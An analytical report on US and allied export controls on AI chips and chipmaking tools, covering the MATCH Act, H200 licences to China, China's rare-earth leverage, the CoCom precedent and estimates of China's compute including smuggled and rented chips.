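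Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, so a chip could be restricted for its arithmetic speed alone. It also added a lower tier for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, depending on their performance per unit of die area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370.

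The restrictions on tools would have achieved little if Chinese factories could have bought etching machines from Tokyo Electron in Japan instead of from American companies. In January 2023, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. In July, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Dutch government did the same for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines.

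Washington soon went further than the Dutch had agreed to go. In October 2023, it set the de minimis threshold to zero for some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a Dutch machine under American licensing. A year later, the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for those models. Little changed for ASML's customers, but Dutch officials were again deciding on the licences.

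In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It set the threshold low enough to cover every generation of HBM then in production, and used the foreign direct product rule to include stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and extended the rule to chipmaking tools from countries such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. BIS exempted two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, because they had adopted their own controls, but it could withdraw the exemption.

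The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office, applied to nearly the whole world. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out. Everyone else had a national quota of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, which in H100s comes to:

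790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000

India, Israel, Switzerland and several members of the European Union, including Poland, were in this middle tier. A country could raise its quota by making a security agreement with Washington, and some data-centre companies could apply for permission to exceed it. American companies with that permission had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

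Earlier controls had denied chips to a rival, but the Diffusion Rule would also have rationed them among friendly and neutral countries. It came closer than any earlier American measure to a plan for managing the world's compute from Washington. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

### Whose power is it?

| Government | What it could refuse | Washington's means of pressure | Main stakes for its companies |
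|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | To limit more DUV sales, or to stop ASML servicing machines in China | American light sources and other parts in ASML's machines | Chinese sales |
| Japan | To limit more tools, or to stop Tokyo Electron servicing them | American parts and software in Japanese tools | Chinese sales; supplies of Chinese minerals |
| Taiwan | To help enforce American rules against TSMC's customers | American tools in TSMC's factories; TSMC's American customers | Lost Chinese orders, which American demand has more than replaced |
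| South Korea | To help enforce the limits on HBM | American tools in Korean factories, including those in China | HBM sales to China; Korean-owned factories there |

Washington can put more pressure on companies than on governments. TSMC and Samsung need continued deliveries of American equipment, so they have to consider American rules whatever the Taiwanese and South Korean governments prefer. Those governments still matter because they run customs, inspect the companies and prosecute offenders. An ally that objected to American rules might make little effort to enforce them rather than defy them openly.

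Washington can also exempt foreign chipmakers from its rules, as it did for two South Korean companies. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, and the rules of October 2022 could have stopped them from buying new tools for those factories. Washington gave both companies a temporary exemption and made it open-ended in 2023. They could then plan further investment in China, but an American agency could still withdraw the exemption.

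Allies also benefit from the controls. Restrictions on tools hold back CXMT, which competes with Samsung and SK Hynix. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own security concerns about China, and all four allies depend to some degree on American military protection. But their companies lose customers, China may retaliate, and their governments lose some say over their own trade. During a visit to Beijing in November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, objected to "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect", according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

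The coalition has agreed to deny China the best machines, but not to help one member dominate AI permanently. The Diffusion Rule's treatment of Poland and Switzerland suggests how other countries might fare if the coalition gave that help.

### The MATCH Act

Berendsen was talking about the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, a bill that would give allies a deadline for adopting American controls on chipmaking tools. Members of both parties introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. Sponsors of the Senate version include the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

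The bill mainly targets the servicing of chipmaking machines. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. Both companies keep full-time staff at such factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. American firms complain that they have lost this business to foreign competitors while China still gets the service.

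Under the 2 April text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), American officials would have 60 days from enactment to list the tools and factories to cover. The tools would include every immersion DUV machine, old or new, and presumptively many other kinds that China cannot yet make in volume to a comparable standard. Allied governments would have 150 days to end sales of the listed tools to China and to stop their companies from supplying or servicing the listed factories. If they did not, the United States would have to impose the same restrictions on those companies itself. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the United States would do this through the foreign direct product rule, and that the bill would cover factories of Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong and YMTC.

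The bill would cover any foreign tool that contained any American-controlled content, or a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. Nearly all chip designers use American software, so the bill would probably cover every modern machine. It would count remote diagnosis, software updates and training as "servicing". But it would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix.

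Later House texts are milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the bill's sponsor prepared for a committee meeting in April, gives allies 240 days and lets the Commerce Department extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. It also replaces the original's policy of denial with a presumption of denial. In June, the sponsor tried to add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). ChinaTalk and Stanciuc both describe the deadline as 150 days, so how long allies would have depends on which version passes.

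ChinaTalk also expects the act to make the controls nearly permanent, because no president could withdraw them alone. But all three House texts would expire after five years. That might be long enough to protect an American lead through an important period, but the law would be a weak basis for lasting dominance unless Congress kept renewing it.

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law, though the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version. In July, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reproduced a news report that the Senate's defence bill would include the act in a package of amendments. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking Congress to keep the chip provisions in the final defence bill.

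The Dutch government has been trying to stop the MATCH Act, a US bill that would curb ASML's sales to China. China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). In early December, with a vote in Congress approaching, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposal "extremely unwise" and sought support from other European governments. Dutch members of parliament wrote to American lawmakers that the bill could weaken the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH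 Act* (2026). Jetten then announced that he would appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would make Chinese toolmakers develop their own machines faster. Farrell and Newman expected this response, though Dassen's company also has billions of dollars at stake. ChinaTalk doubts the bill for a different reason, which is that the engineers who service ASML's machines in China are mostly Chinese, and the factories could hire them if ASML left. Replacement parts would be harder to get, especially for lithography machines, and the bill does not make clear whether independent suppliers could keep delivering them.

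Washington has both failed and succeeded in coercing allies. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. When Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to comply. Many left Iran anyway, because the American market was worth more to them than the Iranian one.

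ChinaTalk argues that the comparison with the 1982 pipeline dispute is weaker than it looks. Western European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas sales to China matter mainly to particular companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted American enforcement against tool smuggling in third countries. ASML depends on its American light sources as much as SWIFT depends on the dollar.

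But the United States also depends on ASML, as it did not on the companies that left Iran. Cutting ASML off from American parts would deprive Intel, Micron and TSMC of their only source of EUV machines and eventually hurt Nvidia's supply of new chips, so a threat to cut it off completely is hard to believe. A large fine, or a ban on sending American parts to particular Chinese factories, would be easier to carry out and still give ASML a strong reason to comply.

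## Can Washington keep the controls in place?

The United States has changed its policy on chips for China more often than its allies have changed theirs. In April 2025, it stopped Nvidia from selling Chinese customers the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier US rules. Nine months later, it made it possible for them to buy the H200, which is more than six times as fast. The controls would give America a lasting advantage only if they survived changes like this for many years, or if each relaxation let through too few chips to matter.

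### From the H20 to the H200

In May 2025, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, President Biden's plan for rationing AI chips worldwide, and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations. The administration objected that the rule gave dozens of friendly countries second-class status, and it wanted those countries to buy American. In July, Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI technology. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes this as a shift from restricting exports to dominating the world market.

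US policy on chip sales to China changed direction twice between April and July 2025. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, the administration promised to grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

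By then Beijing had become the obstacle to H20 sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer accusations that the chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it, and they discouraged large companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e).

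The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the decision into regulation in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, barely qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too fast to qualify.

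The rule sets many conditions. An applicant must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for the United States. Total shipments of a chip model to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from the shipments.

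The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and chips sent from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route gave Washington a way to collect its 25% as an import tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The limit of one half is looser than it seems because it rises with American purchases. American companies bought the H200 in large numbers in 2024 and 2025. If they had bought two million, for example, Nvidia could send one million to China.

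BIS put the rule into force on the day of publication without asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. A later official could withdraw it just as quickly.

### 880,000 chips approved, few delivered

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure. BIS granted these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026.

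To compare that number with China's own production, it has to be converted into H100e. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) itemises approvals for seven Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which add up to 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. If the Nvidia chips were all H200s and the AMD chips all MI325Xs, which are about 1.32 H100e each, the sum is:

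Nvidia: 272,000 × 1.0 = 272,000 H100e

AMD: 300,000 × 1.32 = 396,000 H100e

The other 307,868 chips: between 308,000 H100e (all Nvidia) and 406,000 H100e (all AMD)

Total: about 980,000 to 1,070,000 H100e

In six months, Washington approved more computing power for China than Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, is estimated to produce in all of 2026 (880,000 H100e). If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips, the total would have been four or five times Huawei's output. The comparison understates Nvidia's advantage, because H100e doesn't account for its better software or the H200's fast memory.

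Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. The tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as approved but not shipped. In June, Bresnick wrote in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the Chinese government had not yet approved imports of the H200. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

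Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, that would pay for roughly 80,000 to 96,000 of them, or around a tenth of the number approved. Any deliveries by AMD would add to that total.

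So Beijing did more than Washington to keep these chips out of China in the first half of 2026. According to Bresnick, Beijing recently told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. It also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model), while it considered allowing them H200s for advanced research. These limits protect Huawei's market, and Beijing can lift them whenever it decides that its laboratories need more compute.

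Some critics in Washington care more about who the buyers were. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told Reuters that over 30% of the chips went to firms that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. That percentage is correct for approved chips, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868, but most of those chips had not been shipped. Inquisitr reports that some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences.

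### Tighter again in November 2026

Policy changed direction again a few days before Mast released the records. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule that requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It restores country-based licence requirements from before the Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for foundries to show that a large chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

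The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, not BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Under Kessler, BIS had been moving toward looser controls. He had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. How strict the controls are therefore depends partly on which officials have the president's confidence at the time.

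Nvidia reported on 17 November that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, although it still held licences. Its board had come under pressure over compliance with export rules and set up a standing committee to oversee it. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. But the January rule is still in place, so Nvidia could apply to resume shipments.

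Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on his return from a trip to Asia with Trump that "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Congress could make the controls steadier by writing them into law. Besides the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking tools, the Internet Governance Project lists four bills that would limit the administration's freedom to allow sales. The SAFE Chips Act would require officials to refuse licences for advanced chips to adversaries, and the GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in licensing, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to cloud services. A president could not undo such laws alone, but Congress would first have to pass them, and a later Congress could repeal them.

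### The case for selling

People who favour selling chips to China think the sales are compatible with American leadership. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States leads because other countries buy its technology. He says sales abroad pay for research and keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If those programmers moved to Huawei's platform, he argues, Huawei would eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere.

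The Internet Governance Project takes much the same view. It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost affected American companies $158 billion in market value, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese targets. The American companies' revenue also fell by 8.9% on average, and their workforce by 7.3%.

The research argument has become weaker for AI chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. About 2% of that, $2.4 billion, came from China. In 2025 Huang estimated that a fully open Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion a year, which is only about an eighth of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at their current rate. And as long as memory and factory capacity are scarce, other buyers would take many of the chips that Nvidia did not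 send to China. The research argument would become stronger again if American demand for AI chips fell.

The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology is harder to dismiss. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so Washington could in principle sell it to Chinese developers to keep them on the American platform, while keeping the best hardware at home. Those developers would be vulnerable to a later cutoff, and American officials could see from licence applications who was buying what.

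Bresnick replies that Beijing will not stay dependent on American chips if it can avoid it. China's leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, well before the first controls on AI chips, and have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to fix it. They now let companies use American chips to stay near the frontier of AI while paying for the development of domestic replacements. They know that Washington could cut them off at any time, so a pause in the controls does not change their plans. Bresnick concludes that strict controls would add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency and would slow its progress in AI.

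Bresnick's argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. The Internet Governance Project reports that domestic toolmakers had less than 15% of the Chinese market before the American controls and 35% in 2025. Beijing had wanted Chinese factories to buy Chinese tools all along, but the factories preferred better foreign ones until they could no longer count on getting them. The controls seem to have sped up the factories' switch to Chinese tools. Relaxing the controls now would probably not bring them back to foreign tools, because Beijing has begun to require domestic purchases.

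Customers also need to trust a supplier before they will depend on it, and Nvidia has been an unreliable supplier to China since 2022, mostly for reasons outside its control. Washington cut off sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and those companies lost access to the H200 as well in November 2026. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research academy under China's Commerce Ministry, said of the export controls in Global Times that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Anyone planning a Chinese data centre for 2030 therefore has good reason not to build it around an American chip.

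The repeated changes have therefore done more damage to the strategy of selling chips to China than to the strategy of refusing. Refusing still works if only a few chips get through, and perhaps 100,000 H200s will not close a lead that American companies extend by millions of H100e every quarter. But a plan to keep China dependent on American chips fails once customers expect another cutoff. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, told Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' present operations for another six to twelve months. He said training the next generation of large models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months and the software has to suit the new hardware.

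### China's control of minerals

Beijing can also make American controls harder to maintain. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes those used in the strongest permanent magnets. It also produces nearly all the world's newly made gallium and more than half of its germanium. Many countries have ores for most of these metals. China's advantage is in separating and refining them, a polluting, low-margin business that other countries willingly left to it.

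This was partly deliberate. *Chained to China*, a chapter of a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for making foreign production chains more dependent on China, to deter anyone from cutting off China's supplies. Advocates of chip sales likewise want other countries to depend on America.

The Chinese government had learned from its first attempt to restrict rare earth exports. In 2010, after a collision at sea, it informally stopped exports to Japan, but smugglers undermined its control of the trade, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against its export quotas. The government then merged more than 100 producers into six by 2016, and in 2020 it passed an export control law that resembles the American one in many ways. The commission pairs most of the later restrictions with an American action.

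| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, announced July 2023 |
| Wider chip controls, October 2023 | Licences for graphite, announced the same month |
| Efforts to align allies on chipmaking tools, mid-2024 | Licences for antimony, announced August 2024 |
| Controls on tools and high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the same month |
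| Tariffs, February 2025 | Licences for some tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets |

Chipmakers use these materials in small amounts but in many places. Gallium goes into the lasers that carry data between servers, and germanium into optical fibre. Yttrium, one of the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, coats the inside of etching machines to protect them from plasma. Rare earth magnets drive the motors and moving stages of chipmaking tools. A few kilograms last a chip factory much longer than they would last a car plant, so carmakers suffered first. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran out of magnets. Chipmakers drew on their stocks and paid far more for yttrium.

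The confrontation peaked that autumn. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List, its list of restricted companies, to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later, Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths and on the technology for processing them. It also copied the American practice of applying controls to goods made abroad. A magnet made in another country would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The rules directly targeted the chip industry, since officials would have decided case by case whether to license materials for processors at 14 nm or below and for the most advanced memory.

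Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Beijing also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its April 2025 licence requirements stayed in force, so Chinese officials could still slow shipments of the most important magnets.

The suspensions ran until November 2026. Judging by their public conduct, both governments avoided a new confrontation that month. Washington did add its limits on rented computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry protested that they disrupted supply chains, according to Global Times. But Bessent's remark that the restrictions were sufficient suggests that the administration did not want another round. Bresnick thinks that fear of the mineral controls has driven American policy since 2025, and that Washington may be giving up a long-term advantage in technology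 for short-term calm.

### Which weapon wears out first?

Alvin Camba, a political economist, expects China's leverage to fade sooner than America's. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) compares China's leverage with American chip controls on how long each lasts, how easily the target can find substitutes, how precisely each hits its target, how using it affects later use, and what it takes to maintain. He finds that chip controls have the advantage on all five.

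Camba is most convincing on substitutes. Western chemists developed the main methods for separating rare earths decades ago, and the United States, Australia and Brazil all have large deposits. New mines and refineries are under construction in several countries, and governments are paying for them because China's threats have made cheap imports look risky. A refinery is also easier to copy than an EUV lithography machine. But Camba grants that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer, because the chemistry is complicated and the market is small.

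Replacing Chinese rare earths takes years. Japan started looking for other suppliers in 2010, with a government programme worth $1.2 billion. According to the commission, its dependence on Chinese rare earths has since fallen from over 90% to 60%, or about two percentage points a year. Camba himself expects the new Western projects to reach their planned capacity only in the early 2030s. China's leverage will therefore last through the next five years, which may be the ones that matter most for AI.

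Mineral controls also act faster. A shortage of magnets can close a factory within weeks, whereas a laboratory that cannot buy new chips can keep using the ones it has. The side that is hurt first usually has to concede first, even if the other side would lose more in the end. Washington gave up its ownership rule at Busan after one month. Camba acknowledges that China got something for its threat, but he is comparing how long each side could hold out if both used their controls fully. Busan showed how unwilling both sides were to test that.

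His claim that mineral controls are imprecise has also held up poorly, since the rules of October 2025 gave advanced chips special treatment. He argues that a ban would raise prices for China's own manufacturers, and points to a 40% rise in one rare earth benchmark in August 2025. But an export ban should normally leave more material for domestic buyers, and the rise he cites followed a disruption to shipments.

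The weakest part of his case is the feedback he expects from chip sales. In his account, Chinese purchases of older American chips pay for the newer generations that keep China behind, so each round of adaptation strengthens Washington's control. But those purchases were tiny compared with Nvidia's other revenue, and there have been none since November 2026. Chip controls also push the target to find substitutes, as mineral controls do, although Chinese engineers have a harder problem to solve than Western miners.

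So Camba is probably right that China will take longer to replace its foreign chip suppliers than the United States will take to replace Chinese minerals, which supports the first step in the argument for dominance, that the suppliers cannot be replaced. But this doesn't show that Washington can keep using the controls in the meantime. Camba says the American advantage could fail through a loss of political cohesion, but he treats any Chinese recovery as temporary. Yet each time Beijing can use minerals to win a concession, the controls become a little more like something the United States can trade away for what it wants more.

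### The precedent of CoCom

The United States has maintained a technology embargo for decades before, with its allies' help. From 1950 to 1994, the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) decided what its members could sell to the Soviet bloc and China. It grew to 17 members, including Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. It operated without a treaty and kept its proceedings secret. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and a company could sell a listed product only if its government obtained an exception, which any other member could veto.

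The arrangement first weakened over China. During the Korean War, the members agreed to stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. British exporters resented this after the war, and in 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions without American consent. Most other members soon followed. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971, and for those 14 years Europe and Japan could sell Chinese buyers much of what Americans would not.

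Members also shortened the common lists in 1954 and 1958, and asked for more and more exceptions as relations with Moscow improved. By the 1970s, the United States was applying most often. American diplomats found it hard to refuse a French or German computer sale while they were asking for their own, and the H200 licences put their successors in a similar position. The Dutch can reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling older machines to Chinese customers after BIS approved 880,000 AI chips.

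Enforcement was uneven too. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-controlled machines for milling submarine propellers, using false export papers to hide what they were selling. The propellers made Soviet submarines quieter. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress imposed sanctions on both companies, and Japan tightened its export law. CoCom was probably stronger afterwards than it had been for years.

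Despite this, the core of the embargo held for four decades. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing. It decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines and was still many years behind in the 1980s. The embargo was only one cause, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. Soviet planners also gave factories little reason to innovate. The lag did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons.

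CoCom had advantages that the chip coalition lacks. Its members feared the Soviet Union, which had an army in the middle of Europe. They also sold it few goods, so the embargo cost them little, whereas ASML has large Chinese sales to lose. The Soviet Union had few ways to retaliate beyond its oil and gas, while China can withhold materials that every member of the coalition needs.

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the reason for the embargo, and the members dissolved CoCom in March 1994. They replaced it two years later with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which each government makes its own licensing decisions and no member can veto another's sale. Russia belongs to it and can block additions to the common list. The governments that control the AI chip supply chain therefore coordinate outside it, through bilateral talks and American pressure. They have no shared procedure for granting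 exceptions.

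## How large is the compute gap once smuggled and rented chips are counted?

CoCom's export controls leaked for four decades, yet the Soviet Union stayed far behind in computing, so leaks in the chip controls may not close the gap. Its size depends on how much compute China has obtained despite the controls. Estimates of the American advantage range from 3:1 to about 14:1, and much of the difference comes from what each analyst counted.

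### Chips, owners and locations

The lowest ratio comes from counting chips regardless of their speed. Using projections from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Harithas estimated for CSIS that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and similar models, and an H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Depending on the mix of models, China's 4.6 million chips are equivalent to between 1.2 million and 2.5 million H100e.

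Counting compute by owner gives the highest ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Five American companies owned over 70%, with Google alone owning about 25%. The Chinese figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and excludes smuggled ones. It also excludes rented chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the cloud company that owns it rather than the customer renting it. If ByteDance rents processors from Oracle in Malaysia, those processors count as American.

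Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate counts chips by location, so the processors ByteDance rents in Malaysia would count as Malaysian. China's share may include some smuggled chips, since an importer in China has less reason to hide them than the exporter had. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

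In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is and however they got it. He estimated the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The worldwide total is about 20 million. A colleague independently reached nearly the same figure for China by working backwards from how much compute Chinese AI models need.

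| Estimate | What the analysts counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, projected for the end of 2025; none smuggled or rented | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Compute owned at the end of 2025; none smuggled or rented | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, by location | Compute sold since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
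| ChinaTalk | All compute that Chinese companies can use | At most 17 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | At most 6 to 1 |

The analysts also disagree about some of the facts, such as how many of Nvidia's A800s and H800s China has. Harithas says 790,000, while Zakaria, using Epoch AI's data, says about 240,000.

Comparisons of total operations per second depend on the numerical precision assumed. Harithas compares 8,840 exaflops at five American laboratories (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) with a Chinese national target of 300 exaflops, a ratio of about thirty. He counts each of the laboratories' 2.2 million H100 chips as 4 petaflops (0.004 exaflops), which is four times the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed, the ratio would be about seven. Neither ratio means much unless the Chinese target assumes the same precision.

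### One data centre against another

Harithas thinks a nation's total compute matters less than the most compute that one laboratory can bring together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow the growth of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The analysts inferred, partly from the blur of moving fans on the cooling towers, that the first building was running by June 2025 and three were running by August 2026. They estimate the campus's compute at 81,000 H100e, the power for its computers at 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion.

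That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore have about 1.2 million H100e. Colossus 2 alone has roughly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

Huawei's processors are slower than the H100, so Horinger probably holds more than 100,000 of them. Harithas was right that China could build on this scale, but by the time Huawei did, the largest American site was more than ten times as big.

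China could have larger sites that outsiders have not identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Harithas suggests that China could hide a cluster in an aluminium smelter or another industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity. Chinese developers can also spread a training run over several data centres, though slower connections make this harder. The fourteen-to-one ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger compares two known sites, so it may overstate the difference between the two countries' best-equipped laboratories.

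### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the size of the trade in two ways. One estimate is based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains outside China, and the other on chips for sale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

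Allegations collected from indictments and press reports outside China in 2024 and 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, but two cases account for about nine tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. Another 111,000 H100e seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Neither case has been tried. The Supermicro indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, although prosecutors evidently believe most of the rest went there too.

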